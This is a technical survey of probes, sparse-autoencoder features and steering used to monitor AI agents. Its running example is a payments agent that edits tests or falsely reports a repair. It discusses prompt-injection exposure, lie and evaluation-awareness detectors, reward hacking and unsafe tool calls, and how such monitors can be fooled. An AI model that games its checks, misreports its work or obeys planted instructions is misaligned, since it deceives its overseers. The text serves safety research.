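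The probe may partly detect how hard a task looks, since a multiplication in the trillions is visibly harder than 235 × 48. Its AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.96 within a single level of difficulty, so it does more than tell the levels apart. Sun and colleagues accept that it may still rely on surface signs of difficulty. Without retraining, its AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80 on ordinary search questions.

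The probe's reading was then used to choose a sentence for the start of the model's response, stating either that the model can solve the problem directly or that it needs a tool. Averaged over the six models, this cut tool calls by 38 per cent and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The reading is therefore accurate enough to guide a controller outside the model, but this result does not show whether the model itself was using the information. In Llama-3.3-70B, even the inserted sentence had little effect. Raising the probe's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 should have suppressed most tool calls, but they fell only from 2,976 to 2,804.

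*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) applies the idea to runs of many steps, using two probes that read sparse-autoencoder features before each action. The labels for the tool-need probe come from the correct next action recorded in a public dataset. The tool-risk probe classifies that action as low, medium or high risk, with labels based on keywords. For instance, a search is labelled low risk and sending an email high risk. The labels therefore describe what the agent should do next and how much harm that could cause, not what the probed model did.

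The need probe was right on 75.3 per cent of held-out steps for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The risk probe was right on 90.3 and 88.5 per cent, but answering "low" every time would have scored 88.8 and 86.7 per cent, because most tools in the dataset only look things up. The share of high-risk actions the risk probe found is more informative than its accuracy. It found 49 of 69 for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma.

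When GPT-OSS chose its own actions on held-out tasks, it failed to call a tool on 34.2 per cent of the steps that required one. The need probe flagged about 75 per cent of these omissions, and Tatsat and Shater recommend using it to audit them. On the held-out steps in general, the probe flagged 74 per cent of those that required a tool. If the two samples are comparable, it gives a high score about equally often whether or not the agent goes on to make the call, so it would be a poor predictor of whether the call will happen. A high score is therefore a useful warning when no call follows, and Tatsat and Shater propose pausing the agent in that case.

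*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* uses the opposite kind of label, the tool that the model actually chose. In 12 models, the direction that can be used to read the choice also changed it. Adding the difference between the average activations for two tools switched the choice from one to the other in 77 to 100 per cent of simple single-turn prompts. The effect came almost entirely from the direction that the output layer uses to produce the first token of the tool's name, so the reading is taken very close to the action itself. The paper describes the effect's transfer to multi-turn agents as more fragile.

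### Exposed to an instruction, obeying it or not

An agent that reads emails or web pages may come across instructions that an attacker has planted in them. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) label a step as exposed if the latest tool output contains such an instruction, whether or not the agent obeys it.

Dong and colleagues trained linear probes on eight open models and tested them on tasks, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from the training data. The AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979, though these figures are slightly inflated because each model's best layer was chosen on the test data. The AUROC had little relation to how often the models obeyed planted instructions. Qwen3-8B carried out 24.1 per cent of the attacks that reached it and GLM-5.2 carried out 0.4 per cent, yet their probes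 had similar AUROCs of 0.976 and about 0.95. Two of the probes were also tested on planted instructions that the agent had obeyed, and the AUROCs were 0.999 and 0.992. An engineer who sees a high probe score can conclude that the agent has probably read a planted instruction, but cannot tell whether the agent will carry it out.

For Qwen3-8B, they also trained a probe to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed. Its AUROC was 0.825 to 0.891 across the test sets, compared with 0.959 to 0.976 for the exposure probe. Its scores probably still overstate how well it predicts obedience, because the comparison includes steps with no planted instruction. As with Sinha's first probe, it can separate many of the cases just by recognising an attack.

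The agent's written reasoning gives some idea of what happens after the model reads the instruction. Dong and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge 634 exposed steps from Qwen3-8B that the probe had flagged. In 30.9 per cent of them, the agent never considered the risk in its reasoning. In 47.0 per cent, it recognised the risk but did not defend against it successfully. In the remaining 22.1 per cent, it recognised the risk and acted safely at that step. The steps come from some of the hardest test settings and only one model judged them, so the proportions would differ elsewhere.

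Inserting a short passage of cautionary reasoning whenever the probe's score exceeded 0.5 lowered the attack success rate of Qwen3-8B from 47.2 to 2.9 per cent in difficult settings. Inserting the passage at every step lowered it almost as far, to 3.6 per cent, but the agent then completed 54.3 per cent of its ordinary tasks instead of 69.1 per cent. The passage changed the agent's behaviour, and the probe determined when to insert it.

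### Unused, outweighed or lost

The simplest explanation for such gaps is that the model never uses the information. A model that reads a long multiplication has to represent its digits, and a probe can use them to predict that the problem is hard, even if no later layer of the model computes its difficulty. The truth probe of Tiwari and colleagues fits this explanation, because the features that most affected its score were not the ones that most affected the model's answers. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models (2026)* likewise finds that many facts about a Sudoku or maze can be read from a model's activations, but that the directions its probes identify have no special causal role compared with random ones.

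The model may also use the information and still act against it, because another signal is stronger. Suppose that the log-odds of calling a tool are

2 × need − 3 × pull towards answering directly,

where each quantity is 0 or 1. If both are 1, the log-odds are −1 and the probability of a call is 0.27. Without the need signal, it would be 0.05. Need raises the probability more than fivefold, but a model that always picks the likelier option answers directly in both cases. Someone who recorded only the final choice would conclude that need had no effect.

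In other cases, a model's reasoning or activations indicate a tool call that it then fails to produce correctly. When Sun and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, its accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 per cent, because it said it would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reports a similar failure in base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The right tool could be read from their activations in 69 to 82 per cent of cases, but they generated the right call in only 2 to 10 per cent.

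Researchers can measure how much such a gap lowers a model's payoff without knowing its cause. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play? (2026)* takes the belief read from a model during a game, calculates the payoff from the best response to that belief, and subtracts the payoff the model earned. *STOCKTAKE (2026)*, which has agents manage an inventory for 26 simulated weeks, adds a condition for a fair comparison. The reference policy must receive the same observations as the agent, or part of the difference will reflect information the agent never had.

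### Tabulate the reading against the action, then intervene

To find out which explanation applies to the payments agent, the safety team can start with runs in which the repair really did fail. Including successful repairs would be misleading, since a failed repair could raise the probe's score and also make an honest report of failure possible, without the one affecting the other. Suppose there are 100 such runs:

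| Score for "repair failed" | Agent reports the failure | Agent reports a repair |
|---|---|---|
| High | 64 | 16 |
| Low | 8 | 12 |

The agent reports a false repair in 20 per cent of the runs with a high score and 60 per cent of those with a low score. The score is therefore related to what the agent reports, although 16 runs go against the pattern. If the share had been 28 per cent in both groups, the team could not have used the score to predict a false report, and the agent might well not have been using the information.

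The table cannot show whether the feature affects the reports, because something else, such as a confusing error message, could both lower the score and lead to false reports. The team therefore restarts each of the 16 runs shortly before the report and changes the feature but not the text. It should record which report the agent files and measure the probability of an honest one. It should also examine the later layers and the agent's reasoning between the change and the report.

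| Measurement | Unused | Outweighed | Lost before the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers and reasoning after changing the feature | No change | Change | Change at first, then fade |
| Probability of an honest report | No change | Changes, perhaps without altering the choice | Little or no change |
| Effect of the feature once a rival signal is weaker | Still none | Larger | Still little or none |

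For the last row, the team needs to guess what the rival is. If it guesses an instruction to finish before a deadline, for example, it can remove that instruction from the prompt. A real case may mix these patterns.

Cheng and colleagues carried out only part of this test. Steering along the action direction corrected between 66.2 and 100 per cent of the mismatched choices, depending on the model, the task and the kind of error. They did not steer along the need direction, arguing that no output faithfully shows what a model recognises internally. But they could have measured whether steering along it changed the tool call. Without that experiment, their results are compatible with all three explanations.

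When changing a model's activations has no effect, the result is hard to interpret. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. A readout from the last 12 tokens of its reasoning predicted how settled the model was on its next move, with a rank correlation of 0.771. Steering at those tokens towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases.

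Changing the text worked far better than steering. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it every time if the probability of its eventual move was below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases if that probability was at least 0.95. The choice could clearly still be changed, so the failure of the steering reflects a limit of the method. The readout also predicted how settled the choice was, whereas the steering tried to change which move the model chose. Okcu and colleagues warn that the failed edits do not show that the model didn't use the information.

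*Interpretability without actionability (2026)* reports the same difficulty in a model with near-perfect internal knowledge of its task. The best of four correction methods produced no net improvement at its standard strength, and at high strength it corrected fewer than a quarter of the missed errors. Either the model did not use the information the researchers could read, or their methods did not change the part that it used.

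*Refit the Probe (2026)* recommends a quick check for experiments that remove a direction. After the removal, the researcher trains a new probe on the altered activations. If the new probe can detect the property, the information was still there, and the model may have kept using it.

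## Testing whether the feature's name fits

An engineer who gets a high score from a probe called "deception" will look for a lie. If the probe responds to any edit of a test file, she will be looking for the wrong thing, even if the probe performed well on its test set. The safety team therefore has to test whether the probe's name fits as well as measure its performance.

### Where names come from

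A probe takes its name from its training labels, which often record something simpler than the name suggests. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) follows one recipe for a deception probe, which pairs a factual statement with either an honest or a dishonest system prompt. The statement is the same under both prompts, and the researchers insert it as the model's response instead of letting the model write one. A classifier then learns to identify the prompt from the model's activations. It never receives the last five tokens of the response, so it can't rely on whether the statement is true. Since the model doesn't write the statements, it tells no lies in these examples, and the label records only whether the system prompt was the dishonest one.

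*The Truth Was Never Gone* works out how often that label agrees with "the model lied" when the model does write its own answers. Suppose that the two prompts are equally common, and that the model lies at rate d_h under the honest prompt and d_d under the dishonest one. The labels then agree in this share of cases:

½ [(1 − d_h) + d_d]

If a model lies 5 per cent of the time under the honest prompt and 75 per cent under the dishonest one, and each prompt is used equally often, the labels match its behaviour 85 per cent of the time. If they matched 100 per cent of the time, they would fit both names equally well.

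Naming a sparse-autoencoder unit after the passages that activate it most strongly can mislead too. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found a unit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that a public catalogue describes as responding to cryptographic keys. The catalogue gives this description a score of 96 out of 100. The paper's prompts had nothing to do with encryption, but the unit was active whenever one person in a prompt gave another "the keys".

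A plausible name does not show that the model has learned a concept. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, and automatic explanations of the autoencoders' units could still score highly. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) also points out that a name based on the contexts where a unit is most active may describe when the unit is active but not what steering with it does.

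### A behavioural profile

For an agent, a team can instead describe what the agent does while a feature is active. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, did this for Qwen3-4B in ALFWorld, the simulated household. They collected activations for each step at layer 18 and trained a very small sparse dictionary on them, with 16 units of which three could be active at once. Three of the units were never active. For each of the other 13, they calculated the share of steps in which it was active, first over all runs and then separately for successful and failed ones. They also calculated how much more common each type of action became:

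ratio(a) = P(action a | unit active) / P(action a)

If the agent opens containers in 10 per cent of all steps and in 30 per cent of the steps where a unit is active, the ratio is 3. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then received these figures, the strongest examples and some examples in which the unit was inactive. It proposed a name for the unit and classified the behaviour as positive, negative or neutral for the task.

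| Unit | Name | All steps | Successful runs | Failed runs | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Initial search planning for food items | 32.6% | 67.1% | 28.4% | Positive |
| 7 | Premature declaration that the task is complete | 36.5% | 8.0% | 40.0% | Negative |
| 9 | Opening closed containers to find target objects | 20.9% | 22.7% | 20.7% | Positive |
| 11 | Opening closed cabinets to find objects | 22.1% | 24.7% | 21.8% | Neutral |
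| 14 | Opening closed containers to find objects | 22.3% | 37.6% | 20.4% | Positive |

These figures are more useful to an engineer than a list of passages. If unit 7 is active in step after step, for example, she has reason to check whether the agent has stopped working too soon. But the figures don't fully support the names. Units 9, 11 and 14 have almost the same name, although unit 14 is much more closely related to success. Unit 9 counts as positive with a difference of 2.0 percentage points, although unit 11 counts as neutral with a difference of 2.9. The prompt also tells DeepSeek to make the name reflect whether the behaviour contributes to success, so a word like "premature" partly restates the outcome statistics.

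The length of the runs may distort the comparison too. The overall shares imply that only about 11 per cent of the steps came from successful runs, although the unaided model completed 31 per cent of the test tasks. If it succeeded about as often in the recorded runs, the successful ones were less than a third as long as the failed ones. A unit that was active only in the first ten steps of every run would be active in 71 per cent of the steps of a successful 14-step run, but in only 20 per cent of the steps of a failed run that reached the limit of 50. Unit 8 looks similar, so it may just mark the beginning of a run. Comparing successful and failed runs at the same step number would settle this.

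A profile can also include timing. For features in models that control robots, *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) measured the share of episodes in which a feature appears, how often it switches on, how long it stays on, and how well it predicts the next stretch of actions. A classifier trained on a hand-checked sample used these and similar measurements to sort the features into three groups. "Memorized" features belong to particular episodes or objects, "reactive" ones describe the current situation, and "predictive" ones carry information about later states or actions. The name "predictive" needs some caution, because a feature for grasping could predict the next movements just because a lift usually follows a grasp.

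### Rival names and harmless lookalikes

Several names can fit the same profile. To choose between them, a team needs cases in which they disagree.

Some researchers use probes to argue that models can tell when they are taking a test. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, noted that these probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, then had another model rewrite ordinary requests as benchmark questions. The probe classified 94.5 per cent of the rewritten requests as evaluation, but none of the conversational test prompts, so "benchmark format" was a better name for what the probe detected.

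Devbunova trained a new probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, and it flagged only 7.2 per cent of the rewritten requests and every conversational test prompt. Format cannot explain this result, but the probe may have learned to recognise the sources of the prompts, because the conversational test prompts all came from one collection of dialogues and a single model had rewritten all the requests.

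von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published truth, lie and deception probes against three rival names. For each rival, they built examples in which it pointed the opposite way from the truth.

| Rival name | How the rival and the truth come apart |
|---|---|
| Likely text | The prompt contains wrong answers that a scoring rule rewards, so another wrong answer becomes the likelier continuation |
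| The persona's belief | The model plays someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 and who may or may not say so |
| Following instructions | The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, but only the wrong answer has them |

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. Many also failed to flag false statements that the model made while playing a flat-earther or a medieval physician, especially when the true statements appeared under the same persona prompt. A new probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with an instruction, passed all three tests. That is encouraging, but von Klinski and colleagues designed both the probe and the tests, and the training data directly addressed one of the three rival explanations.

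*Harmless lookalikes* are cases that resemble a behaviour on the surface but are not examples of it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used them to test units that seemed to stand for reasoning, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 units that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. For each unit, they then inserted a few of the words that activated it most into the web text. This alone raised the activity of 45 to 90 per cent of the units, at least slightly.

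For 248 of the units that passed, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what pattern each responded to and wrote text that contained the pattern but no reasoning. It also reworded real reasoning to keep the meaning but stop the unit from activating. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the unit at least half as strongly as the strongest reasoning example, and a rewording counted if it stayed below a twentieth of that level. All 248 units failed this test. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The test is strict, because a determined search can disqualify a unit that usually detects reasoning correctly by finding a few counterexamples. But if the unit is used as a safety monitor, someone may well search for them.

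Ma and colleagues also explain why autoencoders might favour cues of this kind. Suppose the activation for a piece of reasoning consists of a fixed cue of size 1, such as the word "wait", and a part that varies from one piece to the next. The varying part also has size 1, but it is spread over 100 directions, so it contributes only about 0.1 to each. If the sparsity penalty reduces every strength by 0.2 and stops at zero, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8 but most of the other directions disappear, so the autoencoder loses most of the reasoning.

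### TACIT and the tool that the agent calls

An agent's action can be dangerous even when every message in the run looks harmless. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, call this *unsafe tool use* and give the example of an agent that pays an invoice the user only asked it to review. They distinguish it from *harmful content*, such as an explanation of how to turn a drone into a weapon, and test whether "unsafe" is one feature or two.

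The test for unsafe tool use was based on 180 pairs of runs from a benchmark called TraceSafe. The two runs in a pair have identical messages and an identical final action, and differ only in the description of the tool that action calls. In one pair, a user gives the agent a name and password so that it can post a summary online. The safe version of the login tool has parameters called "username" and "password", each with an explanation. In the unsafe version, they are called "u" and "p" and have no explanation, so nothing in the description shows which one should receive the password.

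At each layer, Jiao and Anderson took the activation h at the last token and calculated the average difference between the unsafe and safe runs, scaled to length 1:

v = Σ (h_unsafe − h_safe) / ‖Σ (h_unsafe − h_safe)‖

The score of a run is v·h. *Rank accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the unsafe run has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Rank accuracy was always measured on pairs that were not used to calculate v.

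Rank accuracy reached 0.98 inside general-purpose models and 0.94 inside guard models, which developers train to label text as safe or unsafe. The guard models' output scores did no better than chance on the same pairs.

A direction that responded to any vague tool description would also have reached 0.98. To rule this out, Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool that the agent never calls. In Qwen3-4B, rank accuracy between these runs and the originals was 0.544, which is compatible with chance for 180 pairs. Rank accuracy was 0.956 when they compared edits to the called tool with edits to the unused one.

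The direction therefore depends on which tool the agent calls. It could still represent "the tool being called has a vague description", since this is true of every unsafe run in the pairs and of no safe one. One way to check would be to score a harmless run in which the agent calls a weather tool whose only parameter is named "c" instead of "city". If that run scored as high as the one with the password, "unsafe" would be too strong a name. Jiao and Anderson also did not rerun the actions after editing the descriptions, so "unsafe" refers to a hazard defined by TraceSafe, not to observed harm.

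The test for harmful content used 258 pairs of simulated conversations. Both conversations in a pair had the same scenario and tools, but only one agent produced something harmful. These pairs are less closely matched because the agents' words differ. The best rank accuracy in Qwen3-4B was 0.733.

The directions for the two kinds of harm were nearly at right angles through most layers. Random directions would also be nearly at right angles, so Jiao and Anderson tested for noise by splitting each set of pairs in half and estimating each direction twice. Two estimates of the same direction had a cosine similarity of up to 0.81 in Qwen3-4B and 0.87 in Llama-3.1-8B, which noise would not produce. In the guard models, each direction also ranked the other kind of pair less accurately than its own.

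The two sets of pairs come from different datasets, which could explain part of that drop. Jiao and Anderson therefore repeated the comparison within a third benchmark, after removing the direction that separates all unsafe runs from harmless ones. The readouts had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on their own kind of harm and only 0.30 to 0.37 on the other. The removal itself may have produced the values far below 0.5, so they may be weaker evidence of two separate features than they seem. If the removed direction is the difference between the average unsafe run and the average harmless one, removing it makes the two averages equal. If one kind of unsafe run then scores above the harmless average, the other must score below it.

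Jiao and Anderson used these findings to build a detector, TACIT, which reads a finished run with a frozen model and gives one score for both kinds of harm. They trained it on six benchmarks together and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe runs. They also trained it on five of the benchmarks at a time and tested it on the sixth.

| Detector | Trained on all six | Tested benchmark held out |
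|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Readout of several layers, Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| Readout of several layers, Llama-3.1-8B | 85.4 | 63.5 |
| AgentDoG-4B, the strongest guard model | 62.3 | 61.1 |

AgentDoG had no training on these benchmarks in either column, and its two figures differ only because the second covers more runs. TACIT therefore loses most of its advantage on the pooled benchmarks when it also has to judge an unfamiliar one. On TraceSafe, the best Qwen3-4B detector fell from 86.5 to 48.3. Random guessing would score about 50, because nearly half of TraceSafe's runs are unsafe. The detector evidently learns a sense of "unsafe" from the other five benchmarks that doesn't match TraceSafe's labels.

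The single score also combines two signals. For the linear probe, 23 of the 2,560 entries in the activation account for half of the score difference on the tool pairs but 11 per cent of the difference on the content pairs. Another 16 entries account for half of the difference on the content pairs and 1 per cent on the tool pairs. Two scores with narrower names would be more useful to an engineer who gets an alarm.

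### Repeating the result over seeds

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found the "cryptographic keys" unit while looking for features that accompany failure. GPT-2 small had to complete 300 sentences in which one person gives another an object, and it failed to name the recipient in 61 of them. Of 24,576 autoencoder units, this one best separated the failures from the successes, with an average activation of 10.28 in the failures and 0.18 in the successes. The unit was responding to the word "keys", which happened to make the task hard. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about "the keys" and on only 19 of the other 255. From the average activations alone, a team might have named the unit "about to fail".

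They then repeated the audit with five random seeds, each of which produced a new set of sentences. The model failed on 75.0 to 93.3 per cent of the sentences about keys in all five audits, but the "cryptographic keys" unit ranked first in only one. The unit itself had not changed, because the model and the autoencoder stayed the same. In the original audit, the gaps between failures and successes for the top three units were 2.93, 2.90 and 2.89 standard deviations, so close that a slightly different sample can easily reorder them.

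The model's difficulty with sentences about keys recurs, so a name should describe that difficulty rather than whichever unit ranked first. Other results from the audit support this. Removing the unit did not restore the model's accuracy, and a classifier using the raw activations predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.839 for the unit alone. The audit covers one small model on a single-step task, so it does not show how often an agent's features are interchangeable in this way.

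Training a new autoencoder can also change which units exist. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, varying only the random starting weights. They counted a unit as present in another autoencoder if any unit there had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52 per cent of units were stable, recurring in nearly every other autoencoder, and about 10 per cent were unstable, recurring in almost none. The explanations of unstable units were more often about fragments of words, with 38.9 per cent containing the word "substring", compared with 11.3 per cent for stable units.

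As a group, however, the unstable units occupied much the same region of activation space each time, like different axes drawn on the same sheet of paper. In such cases a name may fit the region even though it fits no single unit.

The share of stable units depends heavily on the settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it was about 64 per cent when 64 units could be active at once, 56 per cent with 128, and close to zero with 256. Six statistics from a single autoencoder predicted, with an AUROC of 0.869, which units would be stable, so a team can screen its units before retraining.

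### Shrinking the name of the payments probe

The safety team can begin by listing every name that fits the evidence for its "deception" probe. It can draw some from the training labels, the highest-scoring passages and the behavioural profile, and a colleague who has not heard the intended name may suggest others. This work belongs under specificity in the evidence profile.

For each rival, the team builds pairs of runs that differ only in the relevant property. It can edit a recorded run and recompute the activations with the agent's own model. The edited text may be something the agent would never have written, and the probe might respond to that. Each set of pairs therefore needs a control that makes a similar edit where it should not matter, like the unused tool in TACIT.

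Suppose the team builds 100 pairs for each rival and gets these invented results:

| Possible name | Higher score expected | Lower score expected | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about fraud | The agent reads a fraud-detection module | It reads a shipping module | 0.53 |
| Failing test | The agent reads a failed test result | It reads a passed one | 0.61 |
| Edit to a test | The agent edits the test | It makes a similar edit to the code | 0.90 |
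| Forbidden edit to a test | The agent edits the test after the user forbids it | It makes the same edit with permission | 0.54 |
| False report | The agent reports a repair that failed as a success | It reports the failure | 0.55 |

With 100 pairs, chance alone can move the rank accuracy about 0.10 away from 0.5. The probe responds strongly to the agent editing a test, and perhaps slightly to a failed test result. Harmless edits made with the user's permission score about as high as forbidden ones. False reports make no clear difference to the score, so the name "deception" does not fit.

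The team should repeat the comparisons on new runs and with probes trained on different samples of the training data. If it uses an autoencoder unit instead of a probe, it should retrain the autoencoder. If the effect recurs but a different unit ranks first each time, the team can name the group of units and report a combined score.

If the results hold, the probe's new name is "the agent edits a test". This makes the probe less useful, because the engineer can find such edits in the file history without it. With the new name, she checks at step 12 whether the agent changed a test at step 9 and whether it had permission to, instead of searching its note for a lie.

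## Testing cause by changing the feature

The safety team now has a better name for its probe, "the agent edits a test", but doesn't yet know whether the direction the probe reads helps to produce those edits. The direction might only record them, as a speedometer shows a car's speed without affecting it. To find out, the team has to change the feature while the agent works and compare the results with runs where the feature is unchanged.

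Steering the feature upward tests whether it can cause edits, and ablating it tests whether the agent's usual edits depend on it. Either experiment ends with the answer when a model answers a single question, but in an agent, a change at step 12 also affects what the agent reads and does afterwards. By step 20, the agent may be working on a different file, even though the team changed only one direction at one step.

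### The next action and the rest of the run

The same change therefore has two effects that the team can measure:

effect on the next action = P(the action at step t edits a test | change) − P(the same | no change)

effect on the run = P(B by the end of the run | change) − P(B by the end of the run | no change)

As before, B means that the agent weakens a test or reports a repair it did not make. Either effect can be large when the other is small. Changing the feature might prevent an edit at step 12, but the agent might then make the same edit at step 14 when the test fails again. Or the change might leave the next command unchanged but add a line about currency rounding to the agent's note, which leads to a proper repair ten steps later.

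The two effects can also point in different directions. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) had five open models begin each part of a response with a heading, such as "Reasoning" or "Search". They changed the activations only at the token that begins the heading, using a direction that points away from tool use. On questions that need up-to-date information, the unsteered Llama-3.1-8B made 2.05 tool calls per question and got 56 per cent right. Adding the direction lowered the calls to 1.50, and removing it raised them to 3.87. Accuracy fell both times, to 45 and 44 per cent. Someone who measured only tool calls would have missed this loss, though part of it may be because the unsteered model apparently had a different prompt.

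Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, divides the effect on a run further, for changes to an agent's actions rather than its activations. The *direct effect* is what remains when all later actions stay as they were in the recorded run. The *mediated effect* passes through later decisions. In Mahale's example, a retrieval step a₁ and a later tool call a₃ each have the value 0 or 1, and the outcome is

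y = 0.5 a₁ + 0.5 a₃.

The tool call copies the retrieval nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise. If Mahale takes a recorded run in which both are 1, redraws the retrieval at random and keeps the later random draws the same, y falls by 0.5 on average, half directly and half through the tool call. In a run where the tool call reversed the retrieval, the direct effect and the effect through the tool call cancel, so the total effect is exactly zero even though the direct effect has a size of 0.25. A total effect of zero in one run therefore doesn't prove that a step did nothing.

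Holding later actions fixed can also create runs that the agent would almost never produce. For example, if the changed agent leaves the test alone at step 13, a replay of the recorded step 14 would have it react to an edit it never made. The engineer mainly needs to know how changing the feature affects the run when the agent is free to respond to whatever happens.

### Forking a run

To measure that effect, the team saves the environment just before step 12 and runs many copies, or *forks*, from that point to the end. It changes the feature in half of the forks and leaves it alone in the rest. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses forks to find the step that caused a failure, by sampling a new action for the agent at one step and rerunning everything after it.

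Restoring the files may not be enough. When *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) forks simulated physics puzzles, it also restores the timers that record how long objects have been touching, because many puzzles require sustained contact. The payments agent may depend on running processes, a database and the system clock. Nobody can take back a real email or bank transfer, so Shah uses simulated tools. Hosted models can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, and Shah measures how often a replay reproduces the recorded action.

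Suppose the team runs 100 forks of each kind, and B occurs in 40 per cent of the unchanged forks and 20 per cent of the changed ones. The difference is 20 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) = 0.063.

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 8 to 32 points. The change very probably reduced B from this starting point, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. Detecting a smaller effect takes many more forks. If the rates were 25 and 20 per cent, the team would need more than 500 forks of each kind before the interval excluded zero.

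A single pair of forks is weak evidence of cause. In an example from *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), an agent reads a test file at turn 3 and goes on to fix a bug. In a fork from the same turn, it reads the documentation instead and fails. The paper uses such differences to train agents, but warns that one pair does not establish what an action contributed, since the agent might fail on another run even after reading the test file.

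The unchanged forks are essential because the recorded run is not a fair comparison. Suppose the recorded run ended in a false report. If B occurs in only 40 per cent of reruns without any change, a change that does nothing would seem to prevent it 60 per cent of the time. Shah notes that rerunning from an early step redraws every later decision, so even an irrelevant step appears to have an effect. In Mahale's example, when the later steps also rerun with fresh randomness, redrawing a step unconnected to the outcome gives an effect of −0.5, the same as redrawing the decisive step.

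The same problem affects a much larger experiment by Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*. They took 1,864 agent runs, inserted a message of advice or correction after every step but the last, and let the agent finish from each of those points, which gave about 82,000 continuations. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone apps, a message at a random step lowered the scores of successful runs by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. These drops were measured against the original runs, which had perfect scores. Some of those runs might have failed on a rerun without any message, so the messages probably lowered scores by less than these figures.

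Even 200 forks of one run show only what the change does from step 12 of that run. To support a claim about repair tasks in general, the team could make ten forks from each of 20 runs, calculate the difference within each run, and base its interval on the 20 differences.

### How long the change lasts

The team also has to decide how long to keep changing the feature.

| Duration | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
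|---|---|---|
| One token | Does the feature matter at this point in the text? | The agent may have settled on its action earlier |
| One step | Does it affect this action and what follows? | The feature may return at the next step |
| Rest of the run | How does the agent act with the feature held up or down throughout? | The text may deteriorate, and ordinary runs may contain nothing similar |

The right token to steer at can be hard to find. Okcu and colleagues steered their grid-world agent at the last 12 tokens of its reasoning, with almost no effect on its moves. They also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through, so the steering came long after the model had settled on a move. This delay may partly explain why the steering failed.

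Changing the feature at one token can also affect later tokens, because they attend to the altered results if the model has stored them. If the scaffold makes the model reread the whole text at step 13 without the change, only the altered words and actions carry over. The two procedures can give different results, so the team should report which one it used.

Steering for the rest of the run is a much larger intervention than steering for one step at the same strength, because steering from step 12 to step 40 affects about 29 times as many tokens. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, point out that steering every token pushes activations away from those the model had in training, and that the text gets worse as these shifts add up. In ordinary text generation, they changed behaviour more with the same number of steered tokens by choosing the tokens least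 aligned with the target.

The change can also depend on what the agent is doing. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) subtracts a direction for *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. It does this either throughout a run or only while a risk score exceeds a threshold. In the second case, only runs that already looked risky are steered, so a fair comparison needs copies of those runs that continue without steering from the moment the score crossed the threshold.

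### Strength, combinations and random directions

Most steering experiments test one feature at one strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* calls this one cell of a grid whose other cells test different strengths, several features at once, or random directions. Its experiments cover only chat answers by small models, but researchers face the same choices when steering agents.

One feature of Qwen3-1.7B was named "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active when the model denied having thoughts or feelings. If the name described the feature's effect, raising the feature should have produced more disclaimers. The table shows how often the model gave one when asked questions such as whether it was sentient. For scale, the model's activations at this layer average about 1,577 in length.

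| Strength added | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Steering in either direction made disclaimers rarer. At a strength of +500, the model often wrote in the voice of a philosopher instead, describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". But only 12 of the 96 answers at this strength were free of obvious repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard check for broken text flagged none of the repetitive answers.

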